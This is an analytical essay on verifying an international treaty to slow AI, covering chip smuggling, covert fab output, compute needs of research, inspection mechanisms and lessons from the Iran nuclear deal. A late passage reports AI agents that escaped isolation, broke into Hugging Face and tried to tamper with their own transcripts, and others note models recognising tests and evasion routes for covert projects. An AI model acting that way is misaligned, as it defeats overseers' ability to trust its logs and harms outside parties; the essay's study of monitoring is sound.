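A wafer count alone would not have caught this, because the records listed the right number of wafers but named the wrong final customer. Inspectors would have had to compare the layout with known Huawei designs, or follow the dies through packaging and into a data centre. The case is a strong argument for tracking chips after they leave the factory. It also shows the value and limits of teardowns, since this one left little doubt about the manufacturer but came only after Huawei had obtained a very large supply.

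### How many chips are already missing

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have found many ways around the restrictions. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of leading a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

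Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. In Epoch's model, it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Under a treaty, such a gap would start an investigation, since the owner would have to account for each chip.

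Customs checks seem to stop very little chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers declared as computer components. The servers were worth about 0.4% of the mismatch.

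Small purchases can be even harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. The buyers bundled the chips into much larger contracts and used companies without the proper credentials. The chips were worth only $1.7 million, but they amount to more than three times what MIRI's draft would allow anyone to keep in one unmonitored cluster.

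Nobody knows the total number of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used press reports and other public evidence to estimate the number for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025. Epoch AI compared two methods, one that starts from known cases of diverted chips and another that multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the likely sales per seller.

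| Estimate | Chips smuggled into China | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 chips in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Public evidence and a probabilistic model |
| Zakaria | 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | The CNAS figure, extended by a year |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Known diversions and the resale market |

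The estimates are not fully independent, so their fairly close agreement is weaker support than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took part of its resale method from the same CNAS study. Epoch's result also depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. If that is 80% of the trade, the total is about 375,000, and if it is 10%, the total is 3 million, before any allowance for false allegations or failed deliveries. Epoch's central assumption is that the allegations cover about 25% of the trade, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but the detection rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

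### Could inspectors find 98.5% of chips?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The estimate relates to the project's scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The author of *Introducing Plan A* wrote some of the scenario. Most of these chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project calculates that a government would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%.

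The blog post uses 1.5% both as a share of China's chips and as a share of all chips. Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents was about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025, which implies totals of roughly 2 million in China and 22 million worldwide. A missing 1.5% would then be about 30,000 H100 equivalents in China or 330,000 worldwide. Both numbers would be larger today because the totals have grown.

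The 98.5% target would be hard to meet for China's chips. Even if inspectors found every legally acquired chip, they could miss only about one in 22 of the smuggled ones. Nvidia's records would be little help in finding those, since they show a different buyer. A Chinese government that wanted the treaty to work could probably find most of the smuggled chips quickly, because selling them is legal in China and many sellers trade fairly openly. But a government that planned to cheat would hold back the chips that foreign inspectors knew least about. The target therefore seems plausible if both governments cooperate, but optimistic if one doesn't.

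Inspectors could also look for the data centres where hidden chips run. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Burying a data centre in a mountain would not solve the problem of powering it. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day.

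Public researchers are much further behind. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch's map, which relies partly on satellite images, covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. Much of the rest is simply in places Epoch has not yet mapped. Still, the gap suggests that governments would have to do a lot of work before they could treat an unknown site as suspicious.

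### What 100 undeclared wafers a month would supply

Suppose a fab secretly sets aside 100 wafers a month for chips like the H100. Each wafer has room for 63 dies. If 60% of them work, each wafer yields about 38 chips, and a year's 1,200 wafers yield about 45,000. In a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, the secret batch would be only 0.5% of production.

That would not be enough for a leading AI company. If a frontier training run needs 100,000 H100s, the fab would have to divert wafers for over two years. The largest sites are bigger. 404 Media quotes an Epoch entry for a data centre with 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Matching it would take six years of diverted wafers. The covert project would also need about 227,000 stacks of memory a year, a packaging plant, and 32 megawatts of electricity to run the first year's chips.

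But a small research cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 27 wafers, slightly more than the 25 that fit in one of the boxes fabs use to move them. The cluster would draw 0.7 megawatts, so a project could spread 45,000 chips over 45 sites small enough that intelligence services might not notice them. A single wafer would supply enough chips for two of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft allows without monitoring.

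The result also depends on the fab. With an older process that had a 30% yield and made chips a third as fast, the same 1,200 wafers would provide only about 7,600 H100 equivalents a year, which would still be enough for several research clusters.

The fab could also cheat by understating its yield. If it devoted all 20,000 of its monthly wafers to this chip, it would print about 15 million dies a year. Understating the yield by one percentage point could then hide about 151,000 working dies, over three times as many as in the first example, even if the fab recorded every wafer. Inspectors would have to watch the testing, retest a sample of the rejected dies and make sure that the fab destroyed the rest. Checking the memory supply would also help, because the hidden dies would be of little use without memory.

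With these checks, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if a country began mass-producing an improved chip. They would see an unfamiliar layout on thousands of wafers, and probably a change in orders for memory and packaging. But they could easily miss a box of experimental wafers. A government could obey every production rule while its engineers designed several new generations of chips, then start making the best of them as soon as the treaty collapsed. Inspecting production therefore can't establish that a country has done no forbidden hardware research.

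## Checking research on algorithms and training methods

A team can develop and use a better training method on the same computers, whereas a fab has to make a better chip before it is of much use. A researcher changes a few lines of code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the results. If the change helps, she tries it on a larger model.

Research on algorithms and training methods leaves several traces. Experiments use chips and electricity. Skilled people choose the experiments and produce code, logs and notes. A new method may also produce a model that performs better than its declared training would explain, and the researchers may publish their findings.

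Model performance and publications are the least reliable evidence. Scher proposes that outside testers look for unexplained gains in models, but concedes that nobody can yet predict well how much capability a training run should produce. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Inspectors could collect scientific papers, as the IAEA does for nuclear research, and this would catch people who broke the rules openly. A secret team would not publish, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on chips, people and records.

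### How much computing an innovation needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on how many chips a new method requires. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage of training. For each innovation, he estimated the computation used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. For example, the experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were about a twelfth as fast as one H100.

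Barnett then worked out which innovations would have been possible under various limits. About half needed no more than eight H100s. About half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, a limit that Scher puts at around 10²¹ FLOP.

The innovations that needed little computation were not always the ones that needed few chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they reorganise the work without changing its mathematical result and can be checked in a few test steps. But several of the nine split work among many chips, so their inventors needed large clusters even for those few steps. One used the equivalent of about 485 H100s. In Barnett's full table, only ten or eleven innovations stay below both 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s.

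The hardware result also depends on incomplete data. Only 23 of the 36 entries include a hardware figure, and 13 of those are below eight H100s. Of the other 13 entries, 12 used more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so their inventors may well have had eight or more H100s. If all 12 did, the share below eight H100s would fall from about half to 39%.

Other gaps in the method make research appear to need less computing power than it does. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which excludes the failed attempts before them and the later work that confirmed a method on larger models. He could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. On the other hand, most of these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to save them, so a team with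 fewer chips might have managed with less computing power than they used.

The computation used to develop innovations is also rising. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the capacity of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. That would help inspectors a great deal, but some of the growth probably reflects richer laboratories rather than harder problems. Barnett thinks a shortage of chips could push researchers towards methods that take less computation to develop.

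### The cost and size of eight H100s

Eight H100s fit in a single server about 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep. C4ADS's figures for Chinese universities imply a price of roughly $30,000 per chip, or about $240,000 for all eight. The chips draw up to 5.6 kilowatts and the whole server about 10, similar to a home charger for an electric car. Satellite images and utility records would not be enough to tell a building with one such server from an ordinary office.

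At full speed the server would perform 10²¹ operations in 35 hours. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take just under four days. Renting the chips for that long, at an assumed $3 an hour each, would cost about $2,100.

A team that ran the same server for a year could perform about 10²³ operations, enough for the published experiments behind 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations. Nine of those 29 needed more chips at once than the server has, so the team could run the experiments for about 20 innovations.

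MIRI's draft would let anyone keep twice this much hardware without monitoring. Owning the server would therefore be legal, and the only violation would be what the owner ran on it. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters reliably.

### Methods that prove their value at scale

A small experiment may not show how well a method will work on a leading model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. With other innovations from the literature included, the total gain was still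 less than 100 times.

Researchers trained models of different sizes to compare transformers with LSTMs, an older network design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, contributed a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold.

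Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

By this measure, the two methods that depend on scale account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain. But that percentage depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. They did not run experiments on training data, and their account ends in 2023, before much of the recent progress in post-training.

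If the best methods show their value only at scale, a covert team would eventually have to move from its hidden server to a large cluster, where inspectors would be more likely to notice it. The transformer only partly supports this argument. It brought the largest scale-dependent gain of all, but its inventors found it on hardware slower than one H100. A single H100 at 40% of full speed could repeat all their published experiments in little more than a day. Chinchilla scaling is better evidence, since the original experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, or a year on the eight-chip server. Researchers need large clusters to get the full benefit of such methods, but not always to discover them.

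Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also found that the largest historical gains depended on scale. He discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments are as large as the leading training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. If he is right, a competitive covert project would need more than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, but a project with fewer than 100 chips could still be too small for intelligence services to find.

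### Whether chips limit the pace of research

Economists can ask the same question in terms of substitution. If a laboratory had no more chips but many more researchers, how much faster would it improve its algorithms? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model relates what the companies bought to what it cost:

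ln(research computing ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company replaces researchers with computing, or computing with researchers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and the company responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but if it is below 1, a fixed number of chips eventually limits progress however many researchers the company adds.

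Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that chips would not be much of a bottleneck. They then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more computing. With this second model, they estimated σ at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

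The data are too weak to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, one per company and year. The study had no direct measure of research computing, so it assumed that every company used one-third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 review by Chan, Winter and colleagues, still calls the evidence mixed. Its authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

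If the first model is right, a covert project could make up for a shortage of chips with better researchers, and inspectors would have to watch people and very small clusters. If the second is right, controls on chips would already limit much of this research. But in the second model, the number of chips needed for a useful experiment depends on the size of the training run a team is planning. A project planning to train on 1,000 hidden chips could run useful tests on far fewer chips than one planning to use 100,000. A chip shortage would therefore hinder a covert project less if its aims were modest.

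### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's catalogue sorts 28 mechanisms by what they target. Eight target covert projects, and twelve target declared organisations, including monitoring chip design tools and fabs. Five would check what declared chips are doing, and three would stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Not all of them detect violations; for example, public statements by leaders that secret AI research is a serious offence could only discourage such research.

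Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits, not by testing them. The table lists the ones he considers most useful for research on algorithms. It also includes resident auditors, which he ranks second for declared organisations.

| Mechanism | What inspectors receive | What it produces | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Testimony and documents from insiders | A lead to a person or site | Rewards from the US securities regulator |
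| Intelligence gathering | Messages, payment records, human sources | Suspected people and places | Monitoring under nuclear arms treaties |
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs, research documents | A notice of a possible violation | Software that scans code for security flaws |
| Resident auditors | Access to staff, offices and records | Regular reports on compliance | Inspectors at American nuclear power plants |
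| Review of training runs | The code for training on monitored chips | Approval, or an unfamiliar method to investigate | Scher cites none |

### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who expose secret AI projects. Exposing a covert state project would not normally produce a fine to share, so the treaty body would need its own money to pay the rewards.

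The protections for informants might matter more than the rewards. Article X of the fuller draft by Scher and colleagues would let informants report anonymously and free them from confidentiality agreements, and member countries would offer asylum to them and their families. The article also covers contractors and suppliers, so a technician who installed servers at an odd location could report it.

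*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as simple to set up but uncertain in effect, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant independently has a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one will report it is 98% with 200 participants, 33% with 20, and only 10% with five. A competent security service could push the individual chance much lower than 2%. The Shenzhen EUV project involved far more people than any of these examples and still stayed out of the news for most of a year after its prototype was complete.

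Intelligence services can look for violations without an informant, starting with people and organisations known to be capable of restricted research. They can intercept their communications and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, then search for projects that nobody has yet identified. Like several nuclear treaties, the fuller draft forbids governments from interfering with this monitoring or deliberately concealing violations from it. The main difficulty is that AI research leaves few visible signs. Scher expects it to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only two of its inputs, chips and data centres, have a notable physical footprint. A government that found evidence of a violation might also have to choose between revealing its source and asking others to take its word.

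Article X would allow leads to be followed up with challenge inspections, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but would not show what was in the building.

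Even a day's notice may be too long for software, because a team could delete its files and unplug its server, although inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Scher also suggests international search warrants that would cover computers and files as well as buildings. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve them, which would make both tip-offs and pointless searches less likely.

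### Code review and resident auditors

At a declared laboratory, an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents and report to inspectors only what matters for compliance. For example, it might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing the algorithm. Scher considers this kind of automated check the best way to monitor declared organisations.

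Inspectors would first have to make sure that the laboratory submitted all the code it ran. Scher mentions one option, a cryptographically signed ledger of the code that the laboratory could not secretly change later. Inspectors could compare this ledger with the chips' activity. If the chips worked for 10,000 hours and the submitted programs account for only 9,000, the laboratory would have to explain the rest.

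They would also have to trust the AI reviewer. It could miss a clever method, or someone could write code that misled it. If the AI were unreliable, it might even work against the inspectors. False alarms would also add to the inspectors' work. At a laboratory that makes 50,000 code changes each month, wrongly flagging 1% of them would give inspectors 500 to examine.

Resident auditors could deal with some of these problems by asking the people who wrote the code. Article IX of MIRI's draft would place them in selected organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading laboratories. They could read messages, work logs, code and records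 of chip use, but not change anything. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors would need little new technology.

This is a strong answer to the claim that verification must wait for tamper-proof chips, but the approach would work better for large training runs than for research. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors look first at the jobs using the most computing. An experiment on eight chips would be far down that list at a laboratory with 100,000. Auditors would need the automated review to search the small jobs, and neither could find undeclared laboratories. To find those, AI Frontiers relies on counting chips, which is much less certain when a government is hiding some of them.

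### Unfamiliar methods in large training runs

Reviewing large training runs could make secret research less useful even if nobody discovered it. A team might find a better method on hidden hardware, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. Scher proposes that cluster owners submit their training code before or during a review, either for all training or for runs above a certain size. Reviewers would then check that every method was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

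Verifiers would only have to recognise that a method was new, not work out who invented it or where. This is easier than searching a country for a small team, and software could do much of the comparison without exposing the code.

The review would miss improvements to the training data rather than the code. A government could spend years using AI to write better practice problems, then train a model on them with an old algorithm. Scher notes that researchers are working on ways to prove which data a model was trained on, but these are not ready to use. It would also be hard to define an illegal improvement in data.

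Hidden chips are the larger weakness. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, even with familiar methods. If the team had secretly developed a method that needs only a tenth of the computation, it could match a 10²⁵ FLOP run in the same time. Reviewing declared runs would keep that method off the biggest clusters, but it could not stop training on hidden chips.

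### How many people inspectors would watch

If inspectors cannot find every chip, they could try to keep track of the people who know how to use them. The notes to Article IX give several estimates of how many such people there are, which differ by a factor of many thousands depending on who is included.

| Group | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common opinion in the field |
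| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Lists of contributors to major models |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of major chip companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Several million to tens of millions | Users of online courses and AI platforms |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. The lists for six models or model families add up to 2,708 people, and Scher and colleagues raised the total to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little information. At the low end, the head of an Amazon research laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall number.

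Watching that many people is possible but expensive. Suppose every researcher is interviewed once a year, and two inspectors each spend two days on every interview, including preparation. If an inspector works 220 days a year, 5,000 researchers would require about 90 inspectors and 70,000 would require about 1,270. Interviewing people only when something looks wrong, as the IAEA does, would be cheaper, but inspectors would learn less about researchers who had raised no suspicion.

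Article IX would let inspectors interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in nearby fields, and monitor where they were employed. Inspectors would have reason to ask more questions if a well-known specialist left her job and could not explain what she was doing now. The version on the If Anyone Builds It site also calls for monitoring researchers' whereabouts. Governments would also set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, so that someone who found a forbidden method by chance could report it without confessing to a crime.

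A list of experts would go out of date as students learned the field, and it would miss people with an entirely different approach. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative to machine learning. Counting AI chips would probably not reveal them either.

### When AI systems do the research

Watching people will become less useful if AI systems take over their work. Chan and colleagues collect recent figures from AI companies. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% some months earlier. OpenAI and Google report that AI assists with almost all of their technical work,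 but give no comparable percentages.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues describe their reporting as incomplete and uneven. AI can also write most of the code without doing most of the research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI's contribution to AI research is not yet strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

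If AI systems reached the level of expert researchers, a covert project would need few people. There would be no unusual hiring, fewer specialists missing from their jobs and fewer possible informants. The project would still need chips to run the AI systems that design and program the experiments, and to run the experiments themselves.

AI models could do the reasoning part of research on a small number of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that a model would use about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) to do a day of one researcher's work, with a range of 50,000 to 5 million. If a server with eight H100s generated 10,000 tokens a second, it would produce 864 million a day, enough to match about 1,700 researchers, or about 170 at the top of the range. This comparison assumes that expert-level models would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and 10,000 tokens a second is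 only a plausible rate for a large model handling many requests at once.

The danger of such a server depends on the unresolved question of whether good ideas can replace experiments. If so, 1,700 AI experts might make rapid progress. Otherwise, most of them would spend their time waiting for results, because the same eight chips would have to run both the experts and their experiments. The project would then need a larger cluster, which inspectors might find.

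Declared chips would be easier to police. Scher suggests running classifiers, programs that sort text by its content, on everything people ask AI models to do and everything the models produce. Companies already use such tools to block other prohibited requests. Users might disguise their work, though, and the check would have to cover nearly every chip because it takes so few to run a model. Another option is to let chips run only approved models, but it is hard to show that a model can't do restricted research. The closest precedent Scher finds is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

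Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An inspector can read everything an AI agent writes without invading its privacy. But records of the agents' work may not be reliable. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues note that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Inspectors would need logs that the AI systems could not edit.

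A treaty could also try to prevent models from becoming capable of research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a threshold on research tests. That would have been more effective before companies trained the current models. If a covert project already had a capable model, the rule would only stop the project from getting a better one.

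### Privacy, trade secrets and freedom of research

Many of these measures would be intrusive even if they worked perfectly. Scientists who had broken no rules might have to explain their career choices to foreign officials, work under software that records their screens, or submit their plans and papers for approval. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Chan and colleagues add that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured.

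Some safeguards are fairly simple. Article IX would let a researcher's own country observe her interviews. This could prevent foreign inspectors from mistreating her, but she might be afraid to report her government while its officials were listening. Inspectors would have to keep personal and commercial information as confidential as possible when reporting to the council. Automated review would help if it discarded everything except possible violations. Scher thinks automated checks of research plans could be much faster than the committees that now approve experiments on human subjects.

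Trade secrets are harder to protect because inspectors could remember what they saw. A training method can be short enough to describe in a conversation. If an auditor learned one at an American laboratory and took it home to China, or the reverse, the inspection would have spread knowledge the treaty was meant to contain. AI Frontiers argues that such leaks would change little, since employees move between companies and states can already steal research through spies and cyberattacks. That is plausible for well-known companies, but the leaks could still do harm under a treaty. Letting software examine the code, and giving people access only after an alarm, would reduce this risk.

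Baker and colleagues propose limiting verification to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could use the system against its rivals. The limit on scale would leave out universities, small companies and private individuals, but also nearly all the experiments in Barnett's table. To cover those experiments, a treaty would have to allow inspections of thousands of ordinary offices and university departments, most of which would be doing nothing wrong.

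## What arms control shows about inspecting research

No arms control treaty has sent inspectors into thousands of ordinary offices, but some governments have accepted limits on what their scientists may study. The most useful case is Iran's July 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that it complied.

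The limits are in *Annex I*, published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The annex restricted research on centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. This resembles a rule on hardware research. Section T of the annex banned work on the bomb itself, including computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices, and is closer to a rule on software research.

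### Limits on centrifuge research

For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced types of centrifuge with uranium. It could run mechanical tests, without uranium, on seven types, using at most two machines of each. Under the annex, Iran could link up to ten IR-4 machines, but had to wait eight and a half years before testing groups of up to 30 of the newer IR-6 and IR-8. For the IR-6 and IR-8, welded pipes mixed the enriched uranium back into the depleted uranium, so the research produced no enriched uranium for Iran to store.

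The annex also limited where Iran could test centrifuges. It allowed tests with uranium only at a pilot plant in Natanz, and mechanical tests only there or at a research centre in Tehran. A test anywhere else was a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors did not have to judge the scientists' intentions.

Design work was much freer. Iranian engineers, including those at universities, could keep developing new types of centrifuge through computer modelling. But before building a prototype for mechanical tests, Iran needed approval from the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the agreement. A treaty on chips could similarly leave simulation alone and require approval before tape-out, although engineers could then build up a stock of untested designs.

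Iran also had to declare every rotor tube and bellows it owned. The rotor tube is the spinning part of a centrifuge, and bellows are flexible joints that some types need. Inspectors could number and count these parts and watch the machines that made them. This monitoring was to last 20 years, twice as long as most of the research limits.

### What the inspectors did and found

According to the IAEA, by 2018 its inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran, an average of about eight inspectors on any given day. They had placed some 2,000 seals on material and equipment, and their cameras took hundreds of thousands of pictures a day. Nuclear Engineering International quotes a count of 402 site visits and 25 short-notice inspections in the agreement's first year.

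The results were good for the activities that Iran had declared. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017), the IAEA reported that centrifuge research had stayed within the limits and that no enriched uranium had accumulated from it. Inspectors could enter the relevant buildings at Natanz daily on request. They had confirmed that the declared machines were making rotor tubes and bellows only for permitted centrifuges, and had tested the carbon fibre used in the tubes. This work and the broader inspections that Iran had accepted together cost about €9.2 million a year.

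Counting parts also raised questions early. *UN Nuclear Report Notes Iran Is Making Sensitive Parts* (Jahn, 2016) reported in September 2016, eight months after the limits took effect, that the IAEA had noticed Iran making rotor tubes and was discussing it with the government. The 2017 report lists the new tubes among the items under continuous monitoring and contains no objection to them.

The IAEA was more cautious about secret work. In the same 2017 report, it said it was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material or activities. If inspectors wanted to visit an undeclared site, they first had to explain their concerns and ask for clarification. After a formal request for access, Iran had 14 days to reach an arrangement with them, the Joint Commission had another seven to advise, and Iran had three more to comply. That delay matters less for uranium than it would for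 software, because uranium can leave detectable particles in a building for much longer.

### The dispute over Section T

Section T banned four kinds of activity. Iran could not simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers or work on neutron sources set off by explosives. It could use certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras only for non-nuclear purposes, with the Joint Commission's approval and under monitoring. The section did not require Iran to declare past work, and it did not mention the IAEA.

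The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that the IAEA's quarterly reports did not mention verifying Section T until June 2017 (FDD 2017). The 2017 report on centrifuge research still covers Section T and three other sections in one sentence, which says only that monitoring continues.

In September 2017, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that "our tools are limited". He said that other sections committed Iran to make declarations or give access, but that he saw no such commitment in Section T, according to the interview as reprinted in the newspaper Business Recorder. Russia believed the IAEA had no authority over the section. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, wanted governments to take any questions to the Joint Commission, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The American ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley,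 replied in *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections* (2017), published by Iran Watch, that the parties needed a common understanding of the agreement's terms.

Albright and Heinonen (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, argued that inspectors could not verify Section T without access to military sites, which Iranian officials had said they would refuse. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied that the IAEA already had the right to visit any site, military or civilian, and that Iran had sometimes let it into military ones. He reported that the agency believed it could do 90–95% of its Section T work under its existing inspection powers. He added that nobody had credibly accused Iran of violating Section T.

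Blanc's argument about the agency's legal powers is convincing, but it doesn't show that inspectors could have detected a violation. The 90–95% is the share of the work the agency thought it could do, not its chance of detecting a violation. Inspectors would first have to know which building to enter, as with the EUV machine in Shenzhen. Blanc relied partly on foreign intelligence services, which he thought had better information than Iran was likely to declare.

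The agency's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare its earlier work and equipment, and wanted the parties to agree on exact specifications for equipment of concern. Blanc objected that a list of specifications could in effect allow Iran to work just below each limit. A treaty that restricts only "dramatic" improvements in algorithms avoids that problem but leaves inspectors with the vagueness that Amano complained about.

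### After the inspectors lost access

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept its commitments. Iran began to abandon the limits a year later, and in February 2021 it stopped applying them altogether. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement.

The effects differed between the rules. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors last verified centrifuge manufacturing and Section T in February 2021. They last verified centrifuge research on 11 June 2025, which is also when they last visited the pilot plant at Natanz. They could probably keep checking the research because it took place at a plant that handled uranium, and an older agreement required Iran to let them into that plant.

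The IAEA says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran made. Inspectors under a treaty on AI chips could lose track of production in the same way. If they lost access to a fab for a year, they could count the chips in known data centres when they returned, but they would have to estimate how many the fab had made in the meantime.

By June 2025, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its declared enrichment plants. Some were IR-4s and IR-6s, which the agreement had allowed only in small test groups. Inspectors had successfully verified the research limits, but the permitted research left Iran better prepared to install those machines once the limits ended.

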